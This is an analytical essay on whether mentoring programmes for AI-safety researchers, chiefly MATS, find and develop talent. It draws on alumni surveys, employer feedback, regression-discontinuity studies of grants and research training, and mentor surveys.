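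In MATS's hiring interviews, the signal that counted most with alignment employers was having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. Knowing the referee matters because one mentor may call every mentee excellent while another says it once in five years. A mentoring programme can therefore improve somebody's prospects by giving them a referee whom employers trust, even if the mentor neither trains them nor learns anything unusual about them.

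There is a little evidence on whether a referee's background predicts a mentee's performance. In one cohort covered by MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 mentees with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 in their mentor evaluations, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Once the analysts took reviewers' scores into account, the type of referee did not help predict evaluations any further. The analysis did not consider what the referees wrote, which should contain most of the information.

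MATS sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter, so it could compare their answers with applicants' later performance. If former supervisors' answers predict that performance well, a programme could learn a lot about many applicants without mentoring them. Mentoring would then be most useful for discovering talent among people who have never done research under anyone the field trusts.

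Employers want standard evaluations from mentors that cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. Mentors may find it hard to separate these. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' scores for technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. This corresponds to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 between the scores.

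The analysts call this a halo effect, meaning that a good overall impression raises every score. Some of the correlation between scores may be real, since people who know the field well may also run better experiments. Either way, an employer learns less from four high scores than from four separate facts. Asking for examples might help, such as a time the mentee abandoned a bad idea unprompted.

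More fundamentally, the analysis lists no finding on whether mentor evaluations predict later work. Employers trust mentors' opinions, and the North Carolina study gives them some reason to. But it is still largely untested whether months of mentoring reveal more about future alignment researchers than a good application does.

### What a trial measures

Beth Barnes writes in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that when she was hiring for the evaluations project she ran at the Alignment Research Center, she felt very uncertain in most cases, even after long work trials. How well people did seemed to depend heavily on things like whether they worked from the office and how much energy and attention she had put into managing them. She would have liked to try everyone in the conditions that suited them best, but she didn't have the time.

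A trial therefore partly measures the supervisor. If Barnes is right, a mentor who neglects a mentee may see poor work and conclude that the mentee is weak. Short trials with very little supervision would take little of a mentor's time, but they would favour people who already know how to work alone. A programme can reduce the problem by giving every candidate the same number of meetings, though some people would still need a different kind of help.

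Some employers complained that three months can be too short to show who works independently, but a longer trial may not help much if the mentor still chooses the question and catches the mistakes every week. A good paper after six months would still be partly the mentor's work. An extension that gives the mentee more autonomy should show independence better, so employers may learn more from an evaluation written then than from one written after the first 12 weeks.

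Barnes also pointed out that employers usually care more about how fast someone will grow than about their starting skills, and that growth is harder to assess. Suppose one newcomer starts at 60 on a scale of research skill and gains a point a week, while another starts at 50 and gains two. After four weeks the first still leads by 64 to 58. After 12 weeks the second leads by 74 to 72, and the gap keeps widening. An employer choosing between them after a four-week trial would pick the wrong person, even if the trial measured skill perfectly.

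The four-week trials that some employers suggested could still work well when the job mainly requires current skill and the organisation wants to know whether someone fits how it works. They are less suitable for finding future research leaders. A programme could improve a short trial by giving feedback halfway through and checking how the candidate uses it, which would provide some evidence of growth.

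### What a ten-hour job revealed

Pallais's experiment with data-entry workers on oDesk shows that even a very short trial can reveal something tests miss. The site offered about 300 skills tests, and the inexperienced workers in her sample had passed 2.7 of them on average. Yet only 12% of those she didn't hire found work on the site in the following two months, compared with 30% of those she hired and gave an ordinary public rating.

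Tests of skill can't show whether someone will do the job at all. About 18% of the people Pallais hired never returned the file or logged any hours. Reliability seemed to matter most to later employers. Among workers with good ratings, a comment saying they had missed the deadline reduced their earnings over the next two months by $35, while a comment saying they had met it raised them by $24. Comments on speed and accuracy had no clear effect, perhaps because employers usually had to click to see them.

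The ordinary rating had no measurable effect on workers who already had experience on the site. Detailed comments raised their average earnings from $101 to $187, but the added detail helped inexperienced workers little. If alignment works the same way, almost any credible reference will help someone with no record, and the detailed evaluations that employers want will matter more for people who have already finished a project or two.

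The experiment supports trials that need little supervision more than it supports mentoring. Pallais estimated that managing each worker took her about five minutes, and she gave no training or guidance. She suggests that governments could offer simulated work that needs little of a manager's time. A research task is much harder to mark than a spreadsheet, but the candidate should still spend many hours on the work and the expert only a few judging it.

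### Saving the mentor's time for last

Nanda's staged selection comes close to spotting strong researchers without mentoring them. He chooses about eight of 32 participants to mentor, based largely on a sprint done in pairs at the end of a five-week online phase (*I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda, 2025). He kept the five-week phase for summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025), a notice on a mathematics mailing list.

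Mentoring all 32 for a full term, at nine hours each, would take him 288 hours. Mentoring eight takes 72. If he also spent two hours judging each of the 16 pairs, the total would be 104 hours, a little over a third of the time needed to mentor everyone. But anyone who grows slowly at first or has an unhelpful partner may lose their place.

Starting with a research task seems to let in people who would have been rejected on their publication record. Five of Nanda's eight mentees in summer 2025 had little previous experience in interpretability, and he says they did very well. The sprint also helped some of the other participants. Five who didn't reach the final stage found other mentors in the same MATS cohort because they took part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can say whether the sprint picked better researchers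 than the applications alone would have.

A programme could find out more by reserving a few places in the short phase for applicants just below its usual cut-off, without telling the sprint's judges who they are. This avoids most of Kidd's objection to a lottery, since a weak candidate would take an hour or two of a mentor's time instead of a whole term. If the extra candidates did as well as the others, the programme would know that its application scores were too noisy to justify such a strict cut-off. If they did clearly worse, it could keep filtering early with more confidence, at least for the kind of work a two-week sprint can test.

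## Do mentees succeed because they were mentored?

The better a programme is at choosing people, the less we can learn about its mentoring from its alumni's success. If MATS admitted only people who would have become good alignment researchers anyway, its alumni would do well even though the mentoring had made no difference. The alumni's careers are still worth examining first, because if most of them had left the field, there would be little success to explain.

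### What alumni reported

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, so 78% were still in the field.

About 85 people didn't reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them did alignment work, to 90%, if all of them did. People who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form, so 78% is probably too high, though perhaps not by much. A later MATS call for applicants gives 80% for everyone who graduated before 2025, counting all work on AI safety and security.

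Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often on LessWrong. Among those who had published, 78% said that the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers. If half of these people meant a 30% chance and half meant a 70% chance, MATS was responsible for about 39% of the publications. Another 10% of those who had published said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

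Mentees can't know how their careers would have gone without the programme, and those who enjoyed a summer in Berkeley may give it too much credit. A few people were less positive. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another called the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in the field. People with experiences like these may also be the least likely to answer a survey.

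The replies also suggest that mentors are only part of what a programme provides. 72% of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Even an accurate estimate of MATS's effect on participants would therefore overstate the effect of its mentors. Still, alumni got less from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience, as we would expect if mentors' time matters.

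MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its analysis gives no response rate, but if MATS sent the survey to all 446 fellows it counted over its first four years, about 28% replied. The analysts warn that the replies come mainly from engaged and successful alumni.

The employment figures in that analysis can't be right as they stand. It reports that, of 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards, about 95% work at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier companies. Some people belong in both groups, but 81% is far above Kidd's count, in which only about a quarter of alumni work either on safety at for-profit companies or on capabilities at frontier companies.

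Alumni's explanations of the causes are more useful. They mentioned better research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from the mentor 21 times. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three received 75 mentions in total, and each can get someone a job without making them a better researcher.

Counting publications avoids the problem of people who don't reply. According to MATS records, 69% of mentees whose last cohort was the fifth to the eighth (203 of 295) have published something since. Only 12 of 87 in the ninth cohort had, but they had left the programme a few months earlier at most.

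The records seem to list mentees who stayed for an extension separately. From the fifth to the eighth cohort, 75% of them had published, compared with 59% of those who left after the first phase. MATS grants extensions partly on the quality of people's work, so a gap would appear even if the extra months of mentoring had no effect.

### Following fellows across the field

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that around 80% of alumni of nine fellowships were still working in AI safety. Its author, Christopher Clay, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni, 218 of them from MATS. He estimated the percentage quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety, and describes it as a rough indication.

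Clay estimates that his profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, because he could find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to ordinary software work has little reason to list it. If only half of the missing alumni stayed in the field, the overall share who stayed falls to between 60% and 65%. One reader pointed out that senior people may remove the fellowship from their profiles to get fewer messages from strangers, so missing alumni haven't necessarily left the field.

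His firmer finding is that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% of fellows went on to another one. If someone does ERA, then MATS, and then gets a job, both programmes can report a success, and adding up their placements counts that person twice.

The same problem arises when people explain their own careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, includes Adam Kaufman's account of how he came to work at Redwood Research. He joined a student group at Harvard, met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed. He thinks the student group was probably necessary for him to take the field seriously, that a conversation with Shlegeris probably got him the job, and that he needed the chance to intern at Redwood. If he needed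 every step, each organisation can fairly say that he wouldn't be at Redwood without it, but a funder who adds up their claims will count his career three times.

Coefficient Giving also surveyed people in the field rather than one programme's alumni. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Six people, or 2%, named MATS, then called SERI MATS. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely begun, and the sample was informal, so the 2% is weak evidence of MATS's influence today. But the results fit the idea that many people are already committed to the field by the time they meet a mentor.

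### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

In 2026 a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began, and only two reported response rates for the surveys behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' guesses.

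The auditor was fairly sympathetic, because most of these programmes are small and have no staff trained in evaluation. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. Funders may therefore know more than the audit implies, but outsiders can't check their findings. ML4Good, which runs short courses and wasn't among the 17, published its own assessment in response and said it aimed to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

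The auditor argues that a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the mentee would not have entered it without mentoring and nobody equally good would have taken the job instead.

On the first step, the auditor cited the 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. People that keen seem likely to have found another way in. This is suggestive, but they would still have needed a supervisor, and someone willing to work unpaid may spend two years failing to find one. The argument also doesn't cover the other 70%, who wanted to be paid.

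In a 2022 course on AI alignment, the share of the 342 participants who worked on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, an increase of 105 people. The course's own report attributes only about 20 of these, or roughly one in five, to the course, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would credit it with all 105. The 20 is an estimate, and a course may not have the same effect as a mentor.

Cost estimates also depend on what share of mentees would have entered the field anyway. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned and published, implies a cost of about $30,000 per new researcher. It also warns that the camp attracts people who are already interested, some of whom may not have needed it. If half of the researchers counted as new would have entered the field without the camp, the cost doubles to about $60,000, and if three quarters would have, it rises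 to about $120,000.

The second step is to ask whether an equally good candidate would have filled the mentee's job. It gets less attention because alumni can't answer it, since only the employer knows who the runner-up was. For example, 80 of 100 mentees might end up in the field, including 20 who would not have got there without mentoring. If half of those 20 took jobs that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field has gained 10 researchers rather than 80.

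The true number could be higher. The candidate who came second may find another job in the field, in which case nobody loses out. Independent researchers, who made up 29% of the replies in 2024, don't take anyone's job, although they may take a grant that would have supported someone else. Some alumni start organisations and create jobs. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a shortage of senior people, not beginners, so the jobs that recent mentees get are probably the easiest to fill with someone just as good.

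The auditor suggested asking employers, whenever they hire an alumnus, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. This would take a few minutes per hire and would also capture a benefit that a commenter raised and the auditor accepted, which is that employers spend less time searching when they trust a programme's selection. Mentoring could save employers a lot of work this way even if every alumnus would have entered the field anyway.

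### Speed as the aim

Kidd answered that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't aim to be the sole reason that anyone gets hired. He also argued that the people MATS selects had no better option, since they would have taken a job at a good safety organisation, with its higher pay and prestige, if they could have got one.

This shows that MATS was the best option they had that month, but not how long they would have waited for a better one. Someone who joined MATS in June might have been hired in December without it, in which case the programme started their career six months earlier rather than making it possible.

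By the earlier calculation, a six-month head start is worth about 490 senior hours if the mentee eventually contributes as much as the mentor, and about 50 if they only ever contribute a tenth as much. Both figures exceed the 12 hours that light mentoring takes, so Kidd's answer could be right even if almost everyone would have entered the field anyway.

However, the question about the job also applies to speed. If a mentee is hired in June for a post that someone equally good would have filled in June, the field gains nothing from the mentee's early start unless the other person goes without work. The evidence on speed is also thin. The survey asked about faster publications, not faster careers, and only 24% reported any speed-up, although people whose work wouldn't otherwise have existed may have chosen a different answer. Speed is one of the easier claims to test because, as the auditor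 pointed out, time to a first job is easy to measure for both mentees and rejected applicants.

The auditor proposes studying past applicants, so no mentor would have to take anyone. This avoids Kidd's objections to a lottery, which were that it would waste mentors' time and that MATS can't make volunteers accept mentees they didn't choose. Kidd also said, correctly, that the real goal, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed directly and that substitutes for it may mislead. But MATS already advertises the share of its alumni who work in the field, and it could calculate the same share for applicants it rejected.

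### Do the best people need the programme?

Several people doubted that the proposed comparison would measure what matters. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports groups and events for people trying to do the most good, asked what would happen if one person in a cohort of 60 produced half of its impact. Comparing people near the cut-off would not measure mentoring's effect on that person. The organiser whose courses of 15 are mainly for the best three added that nobody from the bottom tenth of those admitted had ever ended up in the top tenth.

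The auditor replied that very impressive applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may change little for them and a lot for people near the cut-off. If so, the effect of mentoring is best studied near the cut-off, especially for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

The answer depends on how much a mentee will be worth and how likely they are to need the programme. Neither side had data, and nobody in the exchange tried to estimate either quantity. If an outstanding mentee will be worth 5,000 senior hours and has a 5% chance of needing the programme, mentoring them is worth 250 hours. If someone near the cut-off will be worth 300 hours and has a 50% chance of needing it, mentoring them is worth 150. Even a small effect on the best people can outweigh a large effect on everyone else, so the auditor's reply isn't enough to dismiss the objection.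 The organiser's claim that weak applicants never surprise anyone is also a reason to admit fewer people.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

A near-miss comparison relies on selection being imprecise. If a programme scores applicants and admits the top 60, numbers 60 and 61 are probably about equally good, and which of them gets in is largely luck. If the people just above the cut-off later do better than those just below it, the programme is the likely cause. In the full version, called a regression discontinuity, researchers also fit a curve to how outcomes change with the score and check whether outcomes jump at the cut-off.

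The auditor proposed measuring whether each person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and then whether they have published. Researchers can find both from public sources, without a survey. To reduce bias, the programme should publish its analysis plan first, and whoever looks up the careers shouldn't know who got in. The programme would also need applicants' consent or some other legal basis for using their data.

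MATS doesn't have a single cut-off, because mentors rank the applicants to their own streams. But the applicants who were ranked and got no offer, 63 of them in summer 2026, may be just as useful. They are a natural comparison group for the mentees, especially those whom the same mentors ranked just above them.

Small groups would make this comparison unreliable. Suppose 60% of the near-misses work in AI safety after 18 months. With 60 people in each group, chance alone could easily move the difference by 17 points either way. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, a study needs about 350 people in each group. MATS would take around two years to collect that many near-misses at its current pace of three cohorts a year, so programmes would get an answer much sooner by pooling their records. If they don't, a small and uncertain difference would not prove that mentoring fails.

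Many rejected applicants will also enter another fellowship, as a fifth of the people in Clay's data did, so the study would partly compare MATS with its competitors. It might show no difference between the groups even if both had gained a lot from mentoring.

Rejection itself may also do harm. If some near-misses conclude that they aren't good enough and leave, comparing them with mentees overstates the programme's benefit, because without the programme nobody would have been discouraged by a rejection.

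### Doctors trained at the National Institutes of Health

The closest thing to a long-term test of mentoring is *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019). It followed 3,075 male medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975 to train as researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Those accepted did research for two or three years under an established NIH scientist. This counted as military service, so many doctors applied because of the Vietnam War who might otherwise never have considered research.

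All 3,075 had passed a first screening and been to an interview, and 1,929 of them attended. The study became possible in 2015, when an archivist found boxes of index cards for those who did not attend. People had assumed these cards were lost.

The cards held no scores, so Azoulay and colleagues could not compare near-misses directly. They estimated each applicant's chance of attending from his medical school, honours, degrees and earlier publications. They then gave extra weight to applicants whose result was surprising, such as well-qualified ones who didn't attend. After weighting, attendees and non-attendees looked alike on everything the records covered.

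Before this adjustment, 69% of participants and 46% of the others took a research-focused job at the end of their training. The adjustment narrowed that gap from 23 points to 17. Participants published more than twice as many papers over their careers as the others, but the adjusted difference was 64%. Overall, the adjustment reduced the estimated effects on research output by 25% to 50%. Comparing MATS mentees with rejected applicants without adjusting for differences between them would probably overstate the effect of mentoring in the same way.

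The results also suggest that some outstanding people need a programme. By the end of their careers, 7.7% of participants and 2.2% of the others had reached what Azoulay and colleagues call the research elite, for instance by winning a Nobel Prize or joining the National Academy of Sciences. The adjusted odds were 1.77 times as high for participants, which implies that about 4.5% of them would have reached the elite without the programme. So around two in five of the participants who reached it seem to have needed the training. The programme's effect on publications was also at least as large for applicants who had published nothing before they applied.

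Interviewers may have noticed promise that the index cards didn't record, in which case all of these estimates are too large. Azoulay and colleagues argue that unstructured interviews reveal little, and people who had chosen applicants recalled finding the decisions very hard. Participants also took up a distinctive style of research that linked laboratory work to patients, and it would be odd if interviewers could spot a talent for exactly that.

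People who stayed for two years published 49% more than those who didn't attend, and people who stayed for three published 106% more. A third year probably adds little to the prestige of having been there, so the larger gain suggests that participants learned something. But supervisors could see by then who was good and may have encouraged those people to stay, much as MATS does with its extensions.

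Some of this applies to alignment. NIH scientists valued learning to do research above the research itself, and one Nobel laureate there thought it important that trainees choose their own problems instead of serving their supervisor's project. This resembles the argument for mentoring someone whose current project will add little. Many of the applicants who didn't attend trained as researchers elsewhere, so the study measures the advantage of training at an excellent place over an ordinary one. A comparison between MATS and other fellowships would measure much the same thing.

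The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Two years is eight times as long as a 12-week programme, and even a MATS mentee with a long extension spends only about 15 months. The war also brought in doctors who would otherwise have treated patients, so the programme could change their careers. Most MATS applicants have already decided to try alignment research, so mentoring may make them better or faster at it but can redirect fewer careers.

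### Near-misses for a Dutch research grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares recent PhD graduates who ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a €250,000 Dutch grant. Unlike the NIH study, it had a score for every applicant and a strict cut-off.

Winning the grant helped researchers advance in their careers. Of those just above the cut-off, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%), and after eight years they had received about €180,000 more in later funding. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cut-off.

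Part of the explanation is that the losers applied less often for the mid-career grant. Of those just below the line, 40% applied, compared with 59% of those just above, and losers leaving academia or the country doesn't explain the difference. The winners also succeeded more often when they applied. At the losers' success rate, about 15% of the winners would have won the mid-career grant, instead of 26%. Perhaps the first grant impressed reviewers or gave the winners time to write a better proposal.

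A larger study by the research institute RoRI found a much weaker effect. It pooled about 110,000 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Overall, 26% of people who won an early grant received later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the overall gap existed because the winners were stronger to begin with. The funded applicants' advantage came mainly from applying again more often, not from better reviews.

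These figures are enough to work out what share of successes depended on getting in. The break-even calculation needed that share and had to assume it was one in four.

| Study | Success | With the programme or grant | Estimated without it | Share of successes that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Research-focused first job | 69% | 52% | 25% |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Joining the research elite | 7.7% | 4.5% | 42% |
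| Bol and colleagues | Winning a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% | 62% |
| Bol and colleagues | Becoming a full professor | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| RoRI | Receiving later funding | 20% | 18% | 10% |

One in four is within this range, so it was a reasonable guess, but the range is wide. Success also means something different in each row. A professorship that goes to a winner instead of an equally good loser adds nothing to science, and that seems to be mostly what Bol and colleagues found.

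The Dutch result shows that comparing mentees with near-misses only by the jobs they get could mislead, though a grant provides money and prestige without supervision, so the result doesn't rule out that mentoring improves research. Besides mentoring, MATS provides a stipend, a well-known name on a CV and a reference, and alumni often credit those for their progress. If mentees got more alignment jobs than near-misses, they might have become better researchers or only easier to hire. To find out which, somebody would have to rate both groups' later work without knowing who had been mentored.

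Given how the unsuccessful Dutch applicants behaved, Bol and colleagues propose telling people who are turned down how close they came, so that good people don't give up. Mentoring programmes could do this for everyone a mentor ranked but couldn't take, using almost none of the mentors' time.

Neither body of research deals with weak projects. A programme could study them by comparing mentees who had the same mentor but whose projects informed people rated highly or poorly, with judges assessing what each person did next. If mentees with poorly rated projects did about as well, mentors would have little reason to refuse a promising person because of a poor project. MATS's grades for research plans barely predict who publishes later, which suggests the two groups might do about as well, but publishing is a low bar, and mentors had already helped to shape the plans that were graded.

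## What mentors get out of it

When MATS asked mentors what they gained from mentoring, they mostly named benefits other than becoming better thinkers. Some defenders of mentoring believe it does improve mentors' thinking. If so, the hours mentors spend on a weak project could be worthwhile even when the mentee gains nothing.

### A survey from early 2024

MATS asked the mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort what they had hoped to gain and what they did gain. They most often mentioned helping new researchers, getting experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Helping newcomers and the field is satisfying, but it mainly benefits other people. Mentoring experience builds management skills, and a project can advance because more people are working on it. None of the common answers was specifically about improving the mentor's own thinking, though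 some mentors might have counted better ideas as progress on a project.

About 19 mentors replied, judging by the percentages MATS published. On average they gave 8.2 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend MATS to other researchers, compared with 9.2 for mentees. One mentor answered 2, which MATS attributed to circumstances unrelated to the programme. Without that answer the average would be about 8.5. These results are now dated, because MATS had five times as many mentors by summer 2026 and AI agents can do experiments that mentees used to do.

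Slightly more mentors than expected helped newcomers and gained mentoring experience, but many fewer than expected said that MATS had advanced their own agenda. That benefit fell short most often, though it would most directly make up for lost research. MATS attributes the shortfall to the high hopes of first-time mentors, who had only ten weeks.

Mentors estimated that the programme had made them 18% better at mentoring. One mentor thought it had put them three to six months ahead, so that they would take two or three interns that summer instead of one or two. They considered this more important than the research their mentees had produced. But getting better at mentoring is useful only if the later mentoring is worthwhile, so we can't tell from this benefit whether mentoring is a good use of time.

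Research managers saved the median mentor four hours, and the average was 8.9 because a few mentors saved far more. Mentors were comparing their experience with mentoring without a manager. A research manager therefore reduces the time mentoring takes, but doesn't give the mentor more time for research than they would have if they didn't mentor. The typical mentee reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, which adds up to 60 hours over the ten weeks for a mentor who saw three mentees separately.

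Perez had tried the research-manager arrangement the previous autumn. He said the manager's notes on his mentees' progress, obstacles and computing needs provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. This suggests that the check-ins did not mainly sharpen his ideas, because a summary would have been a poor substitute for that. He may have had more stimulating conversations with mentees at other times.

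### Papers and new lines of research

Some mentors credit mentoring with progress on specific research. One mentor in the 2024 survey said that a project on interpretability benchmarks was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who may be the same person, said he had made progress on ideas he thought were important but hadn't had time for.

Another mentor credited an earlier MATS cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors". A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In *Team Shard*, their call for applicants, Turner and Cloud name a mentee from that cohort alongside an early steering experiment on the language model GPT-2-XL. They also list later papers, including one on making models unlearn things more reliably. Each of them meets every mentee for about 45 minutes a week, so between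 them they spend about 18 hours on each mentee over 12 weeks.

If steering vectors began with mentees, that is much better evidence than a high satisfaction score that mentors benefit, because a mentor's research took a new direction. But the advertisement leaves out failed projects and who came up with the idea for each paper. A mentor can get a paper by having a good idea and finding someone to carry it out, without learning much.

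Such papers can take little of a mentor's time. Nanda spends 18 hours in meetings with each pair of mentees, and he says in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* that the typical mentee publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine-learning venue. Even if reading drafts and answering messages doubled his time, he would spend about one working week per paper. Choosing mentees takes additional time, and Nanda has an unusually strong group of applicants, so most mentors should expect a worse return.

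In an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said that mentoring nine people at once had helped him. He also said that one project came out of MATS. It was on universality, the question of whether different networks learn the same internal solutions.

More recently, he has mostly cited enjoyment and impact. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin that he finds supervising "really fun" and can achieve more by improving other researchers. Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people, with seven doing important work at frontier AI companies and several more in government or regulatory roles. Some of the seven would probably have got there anyway. On *Neel Nanda*, his MATS page for applicants, he jokes that he has spent "far too much time" on mentees and says he is excited to take more.

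Nanda also said that his life is much easier if the people on his team are great researchers. He was talking about employees, who may stay for years. A mentee who leaves after 12 weeks may have only just become useful, and their next employer gets the benefit. The mentor benefits more if the mentee stays for an extension or joins the mentor's own organisation. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, reported that someone from an earlier cohort had been hired to work on her agenda.

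### Researchers who would rather mentor less

Nanda suspects that many researchers supervise people only grudgingly. He also thinks supervising is a very different skill from research, and that the most famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst because they are so busy. Reluctant or busy supervisors may find mentoring a chore and get little out of it.

Wentworth, for example, wanted to mentor less and hoped to hand most of the training to others, even though he thought his summer with MATS had saved the typical mentee years. His objection was about the value of his own time, so it would apply even to a good mentor.

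Wentworth had earlier taken on a single apprentice. In *The Apprentice Experiment*, he explained that he wanted to create "new human capital", not just find people who already had it. He avoided filtering heavily because success with an obviously ideal candidate would have taught him less. The two practised on hard problems outside alignment, but Wentworth thought the practice never really got going.

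He learned a lot from it anyway. He decided that he should have assigned the problems, at least early on, instead of letting his apprentice choose them, and that he should have taught the habit of working from typical examples before covering technical material. After also working with MATS teams, he concluded that about three people working full time in one room stay far more focused for the same amount of his attention. About half the exercises in one of his later posts on training researchers were ones he had tested on the apprentice. These lessons were about training researchers, and he didn't report learning anything new about alignment.

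Other mentors had more ordinary complaints. Some from the 2022 cohorts felt they could have used their limited meeting time better if mentees had been able to explain their work briefly and lead the conversation. The most promising mentees asked other people for help, which saved their mentors time. One mentor from the winter 2023–24 cohort scored applicants on a spreadsheet to avoid favouring a friend, and found it "kind of a pain" for little benefit. Almost all the mentors surveyed from that cohort said another mentee would have slowed progress on their own projects.

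Everyone surveyed had mentored, so the survey leaves out researchers who never mentor because they expect to hate it. Those who quit after one cohort are also missing from later surveys. The survey therefore probably makes mentoring look better than it would be for a researcher who has to be talked into it.

Mentees may also be too polite to improve a mentor's thinking much. MATS noticed that some hesitate to tell mentors about problems, because mentors help decide who gets an extension and may advise funders. One mentor learned through a research manager that mentees would prefer individual meetings to group ones. A newcomer who finds that hard to say will probably also hesitate to tell a mentor that their whole agenda is mistaken. Sleight did question how Perez chooses projects, but he did so while interviewing Perez.

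### Students who teach

Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2011), in *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, directly measured the research skills of 95 science and engineering students in their first three years of graduate school. Of these, 49 both taught and did research, while 46 only did research. Each student wrote a research proposal in the autumn and revised it by late spring. At least two people with graduate degrees in relevant fields scored each proposal.

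The students who taught improved more at framing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The differences are 0.40 and 0.48 standard deviations in the paper's text, but 0.58 and 0.63 in its chart captions. Depending on which figures are right, a randomly chosen student who taught would have a 61% to 67% chance of beating one who didn't, where 50% would mean no difference.

Feldon and colleagues scored ten skills and found clear differences in only two, hypotheses and experimental design. If teaching had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance 0.6% of the time for hypotheses and 0.2% for experimental design. A strict correction for making ten comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which the design result meets and the hypotheses result narrowly misses. The students also weren't randomly assigned to teach. The analysis adjusted for earlier research experience, scientific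 reasoning and the quality of the first proposal, but students who taught may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed explaining things.

Feldon and colleagues scored proposals partly because they distrusted people's own accounts of what they had learned. In one earlier study they describe, 21 of 27 teaching assistants said teaching had improved their research skills. The same caution applies to alignment mentors' claims that they are 18% better at mentoring.

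*The trade-off between graduate student research and teaching* (Shortlidge and Eddy, 2018) examined whether training in teaching harms research. It surveyed 338 doctoral students in the life sciences and found that those with more training in teaching methods had not published less. These students also felt slightly better prepared for research and more confident about communicating it. One standard deviation more training was associated with scores about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on both measures.

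Students chose whether to answer the survey, and many had presumably chosen to take the training, so the more energetic students may have had more training, more confidence and more publications. Their confidence may not reflect their skill, and attending a workshop on teaching is different from supervising someone. Still, if training in teaching badly damaged students' research, their publications should have shown some sign of it.

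Students who teach can also get help with their own research. In *Broadening the voice of science*, an account of an undergraduate science course, graduate instructors reported advancing their own research through undergraduates' projects, some of which they later published. The instructors co-wrote the paper, so they were judging their own course. In *A novel undergraduate biomedical laboratory course concept*, undergraduates worked on the teaching staff's real research, and supervisors described the course as fun, inspiring and motivating. These accounts resemble the MATS survey, in which mentors reported extra help and satisfaction more readily than better ideas.

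### Would an expert gain as much?

Feldon and colleagues' explanation suggests that an expert would gain less. New research assistants usually join a project somebody else designed, so they get little practice choosing questions or planning experiments. A teacher whose students are each investigating a different problem has to think through many designs. A senior alignment researcher already does this most days, so an extra hour a week with a mentee adds very little practice.

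Someone who finished a fellowship last year is much more like the graduate students in the study. SPAR accepts mentors at about this stage, and *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)*, a listing for the programme, promises them help with their projects. They may also get practice in research design. So the mentors with the most to learn are probably also those whose time is easiest to spare, though they aren't the experienced supervisors employers lack.

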